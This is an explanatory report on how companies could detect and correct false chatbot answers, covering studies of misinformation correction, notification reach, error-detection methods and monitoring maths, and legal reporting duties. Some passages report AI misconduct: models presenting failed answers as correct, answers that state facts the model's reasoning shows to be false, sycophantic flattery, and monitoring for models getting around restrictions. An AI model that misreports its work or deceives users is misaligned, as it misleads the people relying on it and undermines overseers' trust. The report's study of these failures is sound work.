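Johnson and Seifert (1992), in *Memory and Discredited Information*, gave 64 students a story that involved explosions and toxic fumes and falsely said a closet held paint and gas. The story corrected this detail either in the very next message or near the end. Both groups mentioned the paint and gas more than students who had read from the start that the closet was empty, and the early correction worked no better than the late one. If the only problem were that readers cannot undo all the conclusions they draw before a correction, the early correction should have worked much better.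 Readers apparently also return to the false detail afterward, perhaps because it explains the explosions and fumes so well.

A correction usually works better when it gives a new cause, such as arson, possibly because the new cause fills the gap that the correction leaves. Connor Desai and Reimers could not confirm this benefit, because their groups were too small to show whether naming arson worked better than the correction alone.

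The fire story may also show an unusually strong effect. In *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?*, between 50% and 81% of corrected readers of the fire story acknowledged the correction but still used the false cause at least once. With a story about a van crash, only 18% to 25% did. The ranges cover different corrections, some of which explained that the false report had been an error or a lie. Calling it an error did not help, and readers given that explanation had the highest share in both stories. A company that tells users its chatbot "hallucinated" should not expect that explanation alone to do much to stop them from relying on the false answer.

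A wrong deadline is probably easier to correct than a wrong cause, because the right date fully replaces the wrong one. If a chatbot wrongly blames someone's headaches on a new pillow, telling them that the pillow is harmless leaves the headaches unexplained, and the pillow may remain the best explanation they have.

### How large the effect is, and what reduces it

In experiments, false information has on average only a small influence after it is corrected. *A meta-analytic examination of the continued influence of misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2019) pooled 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found a correlation of −0.05, where 0 would mean that corrections removed the influence entirely. The remaining influence varies widely between cases like the fire and the van crash.

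Corrections also work less well on real-world falsehoods than on ones researchers invent. In Walter and Murphy's *How to unring the bell* (2018), another meta-analysis, the correlation between receiving a correction and believing the falsehood less was 0.14 for real-world falsehoods and 0.48 for invented ones. It was 0.27 for health and 0.15 for politics. The effect of correcting a chatbot's false answer may fall between those for real-world and invented falsehoods. The answer is often new to the person, as an invented falsehood is, so they have had little time to become attached to it, but it can also confirm what they already wanted to believe.

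A 2023 meta-analysis by Chan and Albarracin reported that attempts to debunk science misinformation were, on average, unsuccessful. Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, objected that it had averaged two different measures of success, how much a correction reduces belief and how much belief remains above its starting level. If belief in a false claim starts at 10 out of 100, rises to 50 when people read the claim, and falls to 30 after a correction, the correction has removed 20 points, but belief is still 20 points above where it started. Averaging these results as +20 and −20 gives zero, as if the correction had done nothing.

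Chan and Albarracin (2025), in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, defend the combined measure. Only 28% of the experiments had reported both effects, and each effect alone showed signs of publication bias. For instance, researchers may leave failed corrections unpublished, which would make corrections look more effective than they are. But they agree that corrections have an effect, which they put at 0.39 standard deviations. If ratings follow a typical bell curve, about 65% of uncorrected people would believe the claim more strongly than the average corrected person does. The separate figures are more useful than the combined one for someone deciding whether to send a correction. The correction effect suggests that it is worth sending, and the other effect suggests that some people will need further help.

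Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections were more effective when they were coherent, fitted the audience's worldview and came from the source of the falsehood. They were less effective when that source had seemed credible, when people had met the falsehood several times, or when time had passed before the correction. Several of these conditions make chatbot errors harder to correct. People often ask a chatbot because they trust it, someone who asks twice may read the same error twice, and companies can take weeks to notice the error. The finding about delay is consistent with Johnson and Seifert's results, because their early and late corrections were only minutes apart.

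### Experiments in which the falsehood came from AI

Few experiments have corrected a falsehood that an AI system produced, and the main ones measured belief in the same sitting as the correction. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) reports two such experiments, with 1,223 Americans in total. Participants read a misleading article in favor of trickle-down economics, which ChatGPT wrote on request and the researchers edited. The article influenced their views about equally whether the byline named ChatGPT or a human.

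In the first experiment, ChatGPT's own warning ("ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info.") had no detectable effect on how much people relied on the article. A longer passage about the faults of AI, shown before the article, made people trust AI less in general but did not significantly reduce the article's influence. In the second experiment, a 77-word correction shown after the article reduced its influence by 0.36 standard deviations. Only the passage and the correction together brought participants' answers close to those of people who had never seen the misleading claims. The correction did not rebut each claim, so a more detailed one might have worked better on its own.

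Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, found a much stronger effect of correction. They asked people to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had them discuss it with a chatbot instructed to argue for it. In the first study, average belief rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale. Participants then learned that the chatbot had misled them, and a second AI conversation rebutted its false claims one by one. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to below where it had started. In a second study, which used a standard version of GPT-4o, belief rose by 11.9 points and then fell by 15.4.

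This correction came immediately, addressed what that person had read, and said plainly that the chatbot had been deceptive. An email three weeks later saying "some answers about deadlines were wrong" would have none of these advantages. Still, the study shows that a falsehood from a persuasive chatbot is not especially hard to correct.

In a later study, Costello and colleagues also had participants write a social media post before and after talking with a chatbot about a conspiracy theory, and say how likely they were to share it. When the chatbot argued against the theory, the share willing to post in its favor fell by 23.9 percentage points. When it argued for the theory, the share rose by at most about 9 points, depending on the model. People seem to be more careful about what they pass on than about what they believe, which should limit how far a chatbot's error spreads by word of mouth.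 But a wrong deadline is less embarrassing to repeat than a conspiracy theory, so people may be less careful with it.

The source of a correction can affect trust in the chatbot more than belief in the error. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, Sen and Lee (2026) had 120 people chat with a friendly bot that made a false health claim, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. After more small talk, a web page, an expert bot or the original bot corrected the claim. Belief in the claim fell by a similar amount in each group, 2.6 to 3.0 points on a seven-point scale. But people rated the original bot's trustworthiness at 5.6 out of 7 when it corrected itself and 4.8 when the correction came from another source.

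The study had only about 40 people in each group, so it could have missed a modest difference in belief. Its result on trust is good for the company but not clearly good for users, because a person who thinks better of a chatbot for admitting one mistake may check its next answer less carefully.

It is uncertain whether such corrections last. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) describes an experiment in which about 2,200 people in the United States, India and Singapore saw real images with false captions. Some discussed them with a fact-checking chatbot, some read a written explanation and some got only links. The chatbot group showed the largest immediate improvement in telling true claims from false ones, but only by about 0.1 standard deviations. A week later, without help, that group had lost its advantage and had declined relative to people who had received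 no correction. People had produced these falsehoods, so the study does not test a chatbot's own errors, but it suggests that an immediate improvement may not last.

### When the falsehood is about a person

Someone like Holmen, whom ChatGPT falsely called a murderer, needs other people to stop believing the story. *Did he or didn't he?* suggests that a retraction can help. In its three experiments, a single false report badly damaged readers' impressions of a person. After a retraction, one experiment found a small lingering effect and the other two found no lingering effect.

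Video may be harder to disregard. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, showed people a fake video in which a local official admits taking a bribe. In one experiment, participants rated his guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3. People who saw the fake without a warning averaged 2.14. Those who had first read that this particular video was fake averaged 0.62, and a control group that could not hear the confession averaged −0.29. The share of the video's influence that survived the warning was therefore

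(0.62 + 0.29) / (2.14 + 0.29) ≈ 0.37

or more than a third. Even participants who believed the warning often relied on the confession. The official was fictional, so some may simply have treated the video as part of the story they had been given. A follow-up, *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, also found that a warning only partly reduced judgments of guilt, and that undermining the witness's credibility did not make the warning work better.

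### Precedents for telling people directly

People who have stopped looking will see a correction only if the company contacts them. Social media companies have done this on a large scale. In January 2018, Twitter emailed Americans who had followed, liked or retweeted accounts that it linked to the Internet Research Agency, a Russian propaganda organization. It first identified about 678,000 recipients and later raised the total to about 1.4 million. The emails arrived more than a year after the 2016 election and did not show which posts the recipient had engaged with.

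In April 2020, Facebook said it would message people who had liked, reacted to or commented on harmful COVID-19 falsehoods that it had since removed. The messages linked to the World Health Organization's page on common myths but did not identify the removed post. That December, Facebook switched to notifications that showed the post and explained why it was removed. X now alerts people who liked, reposted or replied to a post that later gets a Community Note.

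All three programs identified people by a visible action, such as a like, so they missed those who had only read the falsehood. A chatbot's logs would include those readers. There is little public evidence on whether any of these notices changed what people believed.

Product recalls provide better figures, at least on what people do. US carmakers must write to the registered owners of a defective vehicle and fix it free of charge. By typical estimates, owners bring in about two thirds to three quarters of recalled vehicles, with lower rates for older cars. Many owners do nothing, even though the letter is about their own car and their safety. Responding to a notice about a chatbot's answer takes less effort, since reading it may be enough, but the notice also looks less urgent and is easier to delete.

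Retractions of scientific papers rely much more on readers finding the notice themselves. In a 2021 study of biomedical research, Hsiao and Schneider examined about 13,000 citations of papers that journals had already retracted. Only 5.4% acknowledged the retraction. The count excludes researchers who learned of a retraction and stopped citing the paper, so it doesn't measure how many readers missed the notice. But it does show that a withdrawn claim can stay in use for a long time when a journal marks its own page and does not contact the people who have already downloaded the paper.

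### Whom an AI company could reach

| Who received the false answer | What the company may know | Way to reach them | Who would be missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed-in users | Email address and saved chats | Email, app notification, note under the old answer | People who ignore messages or deleted the chat |
| Signed-out users | At most, a browser identifier | Banner on the next visit | People who change browser or never return |
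| Customers of a deployer | The developer may have the text, the deployer the names | The developer alerts the deployer, which contacts customers | Customers of deployers that kept no records or do not act |
| People who heard it from someone else | Nothing | A request to forward the correction, or a public notice | Most of them |

An invented example gives a sense of the losses. A false answer reaches 10,000 people: 6,000 signed-in users, 1,000 signed-out users, 2,000 customers of other businesses and 1,000 people who heard it from a friend. Half of the signed-in users read the notice. One in ten signed-out users sees a banner, a quarter of the business customers get and read a message, and one in ten of the friends hears the correction. The number reached is

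3,000 + 100 + 500 + 100 = 3,700

so correction reach is 37%. If one in five of these people goes on using the false answer anyway, the correction has changed what about 30% of the original audience does.

In this example, the best way to improve the result is to get more signed-in users to read the notice. Raising the share who read it from half to three quarters would reach another 1,500 people, more than reaching every signed-out user would add. A developer that mainly sells its model to other businesses could not write to their customers itself, so its priority would be to agree on a way to tell deployers exactly which answer was wrong and when.

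### When to send a notice, and what to put in it

The case for direct notice is strongest when people can still avoid the harm. The bank's customer, for example, can still act if a message arrives on day 50, before the deadline. After the deadline, the bank should include an offer to reopen the dispute, much as a recall letter includes an offer of a free repair.

The most obvious drawback of correction notices is that a company can send too many. If OpenAI had sent one for every response in which GPT-5's main model made a major false claim, people would have received about one notice for every nine answers, based on the company's own error rate, and most would soon have stopped reading them. A sensible rule would be to send notices only for errors that could harm someone's finances, health or legal rights, and to put lesser corrections in the chat history.

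Vague notices can cause alarm without correcting anything. A notice that names the wrong answer gives people less reason to doubt the model's other answers. Clark and Lewandowsky also tested a general warning that deepfake videos exist. It reduced the fake video's influence about as much as the specific warning did, but it also made people doubt a real video, lowering their ratings of guilt from 2.18 to 1.49. Spearing and colleagues' passage about the faults of AI similarly lowered trust in AI generally, and it did not significantly reduce the misleading article's influence.

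It is hard to correct a falsehood without repeating it. Connor Desai and Reimers cite research in which corrections that explicitly repeated the misinformation worked better than ones that avoided it, although psychologists have worried about repetition because familiar statements tend to feel truer. Repetition should also do little harm in a private message, since the recipient has already seen the claim. The concern applies more to a public announcement, which may introduce the error to people who had never heard it.

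It is harder to be specific while protecting privacy. An email headed "Our answer about your HIV test was wrong" could expose someone whose family shares the computer. The company could send a neutral email that asks the person to sign in, but fewer people would read the correction. It could also make its logs less intrusive by searching them automatically for one error and deleting them after a fixed period, but then it couldn't correct errors found after the deletion.

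The bank's message could be short because the subject is less sensitive: "On March 3, our chatbot told you that you had 90 days to dispute a card charge. The limit is 60 days. If you missed it because of this answer, reply and we will reopen your dispute." This includes the error, the correct limit and a remedy, and it doesn't need to explain how language models work.

### Corrections from the chatbot itself

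A chatbot could also correct its own error when the user comes back, but the user may not ask about it directly. The bank's customer might write that she has 90 days to dispute a charge and ask which documents to collect. The chatbot then has to detect the false deadline and flag it clearly enough that she notices.

*Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested seven models in five languages by putting false academic statements into requests for study materials or research papers. The models pushed back in 65.3% of their answers, usually less often than when asked directly whether the statement was true. Much of the pushback was indirect, such as calling a false statement an oversimplification, and 29.4% of all answers mixed pushback with praise or agreement. Answers averaged 46.7 lines, of which only two or three contained pushback.

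In a study with 300 speakers of English, German and Chinese, many participants missed a model's correction of a false statement. They looked for useful search terms in the model's answer and rated the statement's accuracy before and after reading it. English speakers rated the statement inaccurate only 46.7% of the time after an explicit refutation, and 28.7% of the time after indirect pushback. The statements were technical, so people might do better with something simpler, such as a deadline. But like real users, the participants were trying to finish a task, not looking for a correction. Starting the models' answers with "Wait a minute" produced more pushback, but sometimes also led the models to object to true statements.

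How often a model admits failure can also change from one version to the next. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, trained the same small model 20 times on arithmetic puzzles, rewarding right answers but not admissions of failure. The 20 versions solved similar shares of the puzzles, from 34% to 49%, but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. They falsely presented their answers as correct in 9% to 28% of failures. Even tiny differences in how computers rounded numbers during training could change how often a model admitted failure.

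The researchers tested small models on puzzles with checkable answers and measured whether a model admitted failure in the same response, not whether it later corrected something it had told a user. A larger model with different training may be more consistent, though versions with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters also varied widely. The result still suggests that a company should test for admissions of error each time it retrains a model, because the new version can become less likely to admit errors even if its accuracy stays the same. Feng and colleagues made the small models more consistent by discouraging them from drifting away from their earlier behavior when they failed, but the models then solved somewhat fewer puzzles.

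Once a company has confirmed an error, it can write the correction itself instead of relying on the model to disclose it. The software can show that correction above the next reply to anyone whose chat history contains the false answer. The bank's customer would read "The limit is 60 days, not 90" before any advice about documents, whether or not the model had detected her mistake.

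## What monitoring of live traffic could catch

A company can warn the people who received a false answer only after someone finds the error. In a service as large as ChatGPT, the error is buried in a vast number of private conversations and usually looks like a true answer. To find errors, companies can read complaints, check samples of answers, measure the model's confidence in an answer, and follow what people ask about and what the news reports. There is no standard way to combine these methods. According to Mengesha and colleagues, nobody has yet validated a method for monitoring AI systems after release.

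### Complaints and ratings

Feedback buttons cover almost every conversation at little cost, including those on subjects nobody at the company thought to check. OpenAI finds that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but the rating alone doesn't show whether the answer was false, rude or too long. Ratings also don't catch errors that users believe, just as they didn't catch the flattery in GPT-4o.

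Many people discover a false answer only when it harms them, like the invented bank's customer who misses the real deadline. There seems to be no public figure for the sensitivity of complaints, meaning the share of false answers that users report.

OpenAI also uses these reports to test new models, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). It takes conversations in which users flagged a factual error, removes identifying details and has the new model respond. It then counts how often the model makes any error and how often it repeats the flagged one. Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was significantly less likely to repeat the flagged ones. Peters, in *OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant reduces ChatGPT hallucinations by over 50%*, reports that this earlier model made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on such conversations than its predecessor.

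Testing a model on old errors is a good way to make sure they stay fixed. But the test contains only errors that somebody noticed, so a model could improve on it while making just as many errors that users believe.

### Checking a sample with a second model

A company can find errors that users miss by having a second model check a sample of answers against the web. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes the steps for one set of tests on public questions. One copy of the o3 model lists the factual claims in an answer. Another copy receives the claims in batches of ten, searches the web and marks each one true, false or unsure.

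OpenAI used a similar checker for prompts that represent real ChatGPT conversations, and had people independently judge the claims it extracted. Their judgments matched the checker's 75% of the time. When OpenAI inspected the disagreements, it found that the checker tended to spot more errors than the people did.

The 75% figure does not measure what share of false claims the checker catches. If 10% of claims were false, a checker that marked every claim true would agree with a perfect human judge 90% of the time but catch no false claims. The people also judged only the claims that the checker had listed, so a false statement missing from its list could not lower the figure.

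OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* reports that in August 2025 this method found errors in 4.5% of the claims made by GPT-5's reasoning version, compared with 12.7% for o3. The method found errors in 9.6% of the claims made by the faster main version of GPT-5, compared with 12.9% for GPT-4o.

OpenAI repeated the exercise for GPT-5.2 that December. Aigazine, an AI news site, gives the results as 0.8% of claims wrong and 5.8% of responses with at least one major error. The share of responses is higher because most responses contain many claims. If a response makes eight independent claims, each with a 0.8% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is

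1 − 0.992⁸ ≈ 0.06

or 6%. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) adds that with web browsing, GPT-5.2's reasoning version got fewer than 1% of claims wrong in each of five areas, including law, finance and current events.

For the same GPT-5 reasoning version, the share of wrong claims fell from 4.5% in the August test to 1.1% in the December test, while the share of responses with a major error rose from 4.8% to 7.3%. OpenAI must have changed something, such as the prompts, the settings, the checker or the version of the model, so these figures do not form a trend. Comparing two models within one test is safer than comparing results from different tests.

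More recent figures are even less informative about ordinary use, because the factuality tests in the GPT-5.6 and Astra system cards use only conversations that users flagged. OpenAI warns that Astra's error rates in these conversations are much higher than in normal traffic. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy also told Fortune (2026) that the Astra card does not always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations.

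Disputed facts limit any checker, since even professional fact-checkers often disagree. The checker can also find the same bad source as the model it is checking, such as the forum joke about putting glue on pizza. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* says the models that look for errors may make errors themselves.

### Why asking again misses a repeated error

Another approach is to ask the model the same question several times and see whether its answers agree. A model that is making up a date may give a different one each time. Semantic entropy measures this disagreement. Software groups the answers by meaning, so that "60 days" and "two months" might count as the same answer, and then calculates

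H = −Σ p ln p

where p is the share of answers in each group. Suppose the bank asks its chatbot about the dispute deadline 15 times. If five answers are 45 days, five are 60 and five are 90, each share is one third and H is about 1.1, which is a warning sign. If all 15 answers are 90 days, H is zero. It would also be zero if all 15 were the correct 60 days, so the method cannot distinguish a firmly held error from a firmly held fact.

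*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compares how well several detectors catch errors that a model repeats and errors that vary. The researchers put trivia and science questions to four small, publicly downloadable models and drew 15 extra answers to each question. They called a wrong answer a self-consistent error if all 15 extra answers meant the same thing as the original.

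Each score below is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The ranges cover the four models and both sets of questions.

| Detector | Errors that vary | Errors that repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probability the model gave to the words of its answer | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
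| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe of the model's internal states | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
| The same probe plus one on a second model | 0.89–0.95 | 0.79–0.88 |

Semantic entropy detected errors very well when the model's wrong answers varied, but did no better than guessing when the model repeated the same wrong answer. It often scored below 0.5 on repeated errors because a model sometimes varies its answer even when its original answer is right, which makes that correct answer look more suspicious than an error the model always repeats. *SAC3* (2023) describes a case in which ChatGPT first answered a question about a US senator correctly but gave several wrong answers when the researchers made its word choices more random.

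Repeated errors may also make up a growing share of the errors that remain. Tan and colleagues found that larger models made far fewer errors that varied, but about as many repeated ones, or slightly more. Their largest model had 72 billion parameters and dates from 2024, so the pattern may not hold for today's best models. But it fits Ding's finding that different students' prompts to GPT-4.1 kept producing the same wrong answers.

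Reading a model's reasoning for signs of dishonesty has a similar blind spot. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, used a model to look for 20 kinds of misbehavior in about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. One kind, "fabricated facts", covers answers that present something as true when the model's reasoning indicates that it is not. GPT-5.4 did this in about 322 of every 100,000 answers.

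That is far below the 5.8% of GPT-5.2's responses that reportedly contained a major error. The two figures come from different models and samples, but the gap suggests that most false answers are honest mistakes that leave no sign in the reasoning. Even the fabrications are hard to count. OpenAI acknowledges in the GPT-5.6 card that its grader for them has lower precision, so more of its flags are wrong.

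### Probes and second opinions

A probe is a small program that analyzes the numbers a model computes internally as it processes an answer. Researchers train it on answers known to be right or wrong so that it learns which patterns in those numbers tend to go with errors. For the results in the table, Tan and colleagues trained each probe on one set of questions and tested it on the other. This is the fairer test for live use, where people ask about subjects missing from the training examples.

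Probes caught repeated errors better than the other methods that used only the model itself, and adding a second model improved detection further. The second model reads the first model's answer, a separate probe scores the second model's internal states, and a weighted average combines the two probes' scores. In one comparison on repeated errors, the probe on a 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.83 alone and 0.88 when combined with the probe on a model ten times its size. The best weighting gave the larger model's probe 85% of the weight.

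A second model helps because models often have different misconceptions. Of the questions to which one model always gave the same wrong answer, a larger model from another company consistently repeated the error on only 9.6%. That is much less overlap than in the multiple-choice tests, but a second model will still miss any misconception that both share.

OpenAI already runs something similar on live traffic for GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, using classifiers that read the model's internal activity and can stop an unsafe answer while the model is still writing it. The classifiers focus on sensitive domains, and the system card does not mention using them to catch factual errors. Such errors may be harder to recognize, because nothing in the wording of "90 days" or "60 days" shows which is true, while instructions for making a weapon look different from ordinary chemistry help.

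A bank that licenses a model over the internet usually cannot see the model's internal states. But it could have a downloadable model read the chatbot's answers and use a probe on the downloadable model's internal states. In the same comparison, the probe on the larger model scored 0.87 without access to the first model's internal states. This result comes from science questions and a small model, so the bank would first have to test the method on its own chatbot.

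### Topic clusters and the news

A company may also want to know what people are asking about without having staff read their conversations. In 2024, Anthropic described a system for this called Clio. A model summarizes each conversation and leaves out private details, software groups similar summaries, and a model names each group. Staff see only groups above a minimum size. Clio recovered the topics with 94% accuracy when Anthropic tested it on artificial conversations with known topics.

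That figure measures sorting accuracy, and a correctly sorted cluster can still contain many false answers. Clusters are more useful for deciding what to check. If questions about a shooting surge, or a new group of users objects to the same answer, the company can use its fact-checking model on those conversations. The minimum cluster size protects privacy, but it also hides errors that only a few people receive.

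Monitoring the news takes few resources and requires no access to conversations. A news report or fact check usually states the false claim exactly, so staff know what to search for. However, most errors never reach the news. Full Fact's tests suggest that the method is still worth using, because models repeated claims after the charity had published corrections.

### Why most alarms would be false

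Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when errors are rare. Suppose a chatbot gives 1 billion answers a day and 2% of them, or 20 million, are seriously false. A detector flags 80% of the false answers but also wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones:

20 million × 0.80 = 16 million false answers flagged

980 million × 0.05 = 49 million sound answers flagged

The detector raises 65 million flags a day, 16 million of which are correct, so its precision is about 25%. It also misses 4 million false answers. The scores in the table above do not show this problem because they do not depend on how common errors are.

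People could not review so many flags. At five minutes each, the work would take about 677,000 people working eight hours a day. The company also could not send a correction for every flag, because three out of four flagged answers would be right.

A second automatic check of the flagged answers would raise precision to about 84%, if the second detector had the same error rates as the first and its errors were unrelated. It would confirm the flags on 12.8 million false answers and 2.45 million sound ones, but the two detectors together would catch only 64% of the false answers. The gain in precision would probably be smaller in practice, because two detectors that rely on the same misleading web page will make the same mistake.

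This problem gets worse as chatbots become more accurate. If the share of seriously false answers fell from 2% to 1%, the same detector would raise 57.5 million flags, and only 14% of them would be correct. To maintain precision, the detector's false alarm rate has to fall along with the chatbot's error rate.

### How long a rare falsehood could last

Now suppose one particular falsehood appears in 1 of every 10 million answers. With 1 billion answers a day, 100 people receive it daily. The company checks 100,000 random answers a day, so the expected number of copies in its daily sample is

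100,000 / 10,000,000 = 0.01

which means about a 1% chance of sampling the falsehood on any given day. The chance of having missed it every day falls to one half after about 69 days:

0.99⁶⁹ ≈ 0.50

By then, about 6,900 people have received the false answer. If the checker recognizes only 70% of the errors it sees, the daily chance of catching the falsehood drops to 0.7%. It then takes about 99 days to reach an even chance of catching it, and about 9,900 people receive the false answer in that time.

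A more common falsehood would be found sooner, but it would have reached just as many people by then. If 10,000 people a day received it, a perfect checker would have an even chance of finding it within 17 hours, and by then it would also have reached about 6,900 people. That number depends mainly on the share of traffic the company checks, which here is one answer in 10,000. A falsehood that reaches only 5,000 people before it disappears has about a 39% chance of appearing in the sample and about a 30% chance of being caught by the weaker checker.

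Sampling the falsehood once may not be enough either. If the checker has the same error rates as the detector in the first example, it raises about 6,500 flags a day from its 100,000 answers, and the falsehood is one of them. Staff might take it for an isolated error. Ten instances would look more like a pattern, but sampling that many would take 1,000 days on average.

Williams and colleagues also used ten in their search for new kinds of misbehavior, assuming that their audit would notice any new kind that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 conversations. On that assumption, they could expect to find one that occurred in about 1 of every 35,000 answers. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the limit at about 1 in 200,000 messages for behaviors that the company already knows how to look for. The falsehood in this example is 50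 times rarer than that limit.

Complaints can reveal a false answer more often than random checks do. If one recipient in 10,000 recognized the error and reported it, reports would arrive as often as the sample turned up the falsehood. If one in 1,000 did, the company would have an even chance of receiving a report within a week. It would still have to pick that report out from all the others and check it.

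### Checking the answers that matter most

A company can improve these odds by concentrating its checks on questions where errors do the most harm. Suppose medical, legal, electoral and breaking-news questions make up 5% of traffic, or 50 million answers a day, and 1 million of those answers concern elections. Suppose the falsehood is about a voting deadline. The table uses the same 100,000 daily checks and the same checker, which recognizes 70% of errors.

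| Where the checks go | Answers a day | Copies sampled a day | Time to an even chance of detection | Exposures by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 1 billion | 0.01 | 99 days | 9,900 |
| Medical, legal, electoral and breaking news | 50 million | 0.2 | 5 days | 500 |
| Elections only | 1 million | 10 | Between 2 and 3 hours | 10 |

The improvement is large because the falsehood is much more common in answers to election questions than in traffic as a whole. OpenAI has used a model to sort test prompts into areas such as law and current events, so this kind of targeting is feasible. But if the company moved all its checks to elections, errors on other subjects would go unchecked, and a wrong deadline for card disputes could last until somebody complained. It would make sense to keep some random checks for subjects nobody thought to include.

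Breaking news favors quick, narrow checks even more. Imagine that a million people ask about a shooting within a few hours, and 1% of the answers name the wrong suspect. Checking 300 of those answers gives about a 95% chance of seeing at least one that does:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

The checker may not be able to tell that the name is wrong, because early reports conflict and the police have not named anyone. It could instead look for answers that name a suspect without an official source. This rule could have caught the false accusation Grok made after Charlie Kirk's death, even before anyone knew who the real suspect was.

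Targeting also saves money. If a web search check cost a hypothetical 5 cents per answer, checking 100,000 answers a day would cost $5,000, while checking all 1 billion would cost $50 million. Semantic entropy can be expensive too, since the method of Tan and colleagues generates 15 extra answers to each question and then compares their meanings. A probe costs much less because it uses numbers the model has already computed. It would be sensible to run a probe on every answer and use web search only for answers that look suspicious or could do serious harm.

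OpenAI monitors all the work Astra does with tools for customers, looking for signs of misaligned behavior such as getting around restrictions. It says this takes significant computing power. This suggests that companies don't check many more answers for factual errors partly because they give it a lower priority.

### Conversations that monitoring leaves out

Williams and colleagues had access to OpenAI's data but left out much of its traffic. They used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They also excluded temporary chats, business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise, conversations with file attachments, and all traffic through the interface other companies use to build products.

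These exclusions are far from random, so they could slow detection. If conversations were left out at random, the same number of checks would find the falsehood just as quickly, because it would be just as common in the rest. But the sample would leave out a lawyer who uploads a contract and asks what it means, as well as every customer of the invented bank, whose chatbot uses the developer's model through that interface.

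The bank can see this traffic and, unlike the developer, knows the right answers. It could compare every deadline its chatbot mentions with a list of its real ones and block any answer that doesn't match. That simple check would catch "90 days" the first time. It would miss errors about anything not on the list, such as tax law, but it covers the subject on which customers are most likely to rely on the chatbot.

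Deleting conversations limits what a company can do after it finds an error. Suppose it keeps conversations for 30 days and finds the rare falsehood on day 99. About 9,900 people have received it, but the logs contain only about 3,000 of them. The company can fix the chatbot, but it can't identify the other 6,900. Faster detection would therefore also help people who have already received the answer, since a larger share of them would still be in the logs.

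Removing identities can have the same effect. Before Williams and colleagues analyzed any conversations, OpenAI's software removed account details and other identifying information. This protects privacy and does no harm when the aim is to estimate an error rate. But a company that wants to warn people would need a separate way to search the original logs for the false claim, with strict limits on who can use it and why.

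Outsiders see even less because, as OpenAI points out, laboratories usually cannot share private conversations with independent researchers. Williams and colleagues tested a public substitute called WildChat, which contains conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users agreed to publication. They had newer models answer 100,000 of its prompts and used the results to estimate how often those models would misbehave in real use. The estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for estimates based on recent private data. That is accurate enough to show roughly which problems are common, but prompts from 2024 or earlier cannot show what a chatbot tells people about this week's news.

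### The errors a company could realistically find

Sudden, widespread changes are the easiest to detect, even with an imprecise checker. In the daily sample of 100,000 answers, the checker normally flags about 6,500. If the share of false answers rose from 2% to 3%, it would flag about 7,250. Chance usually moves the count by only about 80, so the jump would stand out on the first day. False alarms matter less here because their number would be about the same before and after the change.

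Real traffic is less steady than this. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehavior often varied more from week to week under one model than they changed when OpenAI introduced the next, although changes to the system prompt may explain some of this. A small rise, or a serious fault in a small part of the system, could easily go unnoticed. Anthropic's misrouting bug at first affected about 0.8% of requests to one model. If a bug like that doubled the share of false answers among those requests, the daily sample would contain only about 12 extra flags. Comparing flag rates across servers and software versions would make such a fault much easier to see.

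Errors that many people receive are the next easiest to catch, because they appear repeatedly in the sample and in complaints. A falsehood in 1 of every 100,000 answers would appear about once a day in the random checks, and the checker would probably flag it nine or ten times within two weeks. By then about 140,000 people would have received it, so there would still be many people to warn.

Known false claims are easier still, because the company can look for them directly. It could take each new fact check and put the claim to its own model in 50 different wordings. Even if the model repeated the falsehood only 5% of the time, the chance of catching it at least once would be about 92%:

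1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92

With 200 new fact checks a day, this would require 10,000 answers, a tenth of the random sample, and would not involve reading anyone's private conversations. If the model repeats a claim, staff can search the logs for it, as OpenAI did when it counted mentions of goblins. A match would identify the error and the people who received it. Asking the same questions again every day would show whether the error had returned after a repair.

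None of this works well for a new falsehood that reaches 50 people and concerns a subject nobody has listed for monitoring. If the company checks one in every 10,000 answers, the falsehood has about a 1 in 200 chance of appearing in the sample. The company will most likely learn of it from one of those 50 people, if any of them finds out the answer was wrong.

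## Who must report, correct or pay under the law

A company that discovers a serious false answer may have to tell an authority, correct the statement and compensate anyone the answer harmed. These duties come from different laws, so a company can meet one and still fail to meet the others. Suppose a man asks a general-purpose chatbot how much of his heart medicine to take. It gives ten times the right dose without hedging, and he spends a week in the hospital. Another 400 people have received the same answer.

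### Telling an authority

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act probably covers this overdose. It applies to developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. The main models behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude probably all exceed that threshold. Their developers must track serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models.

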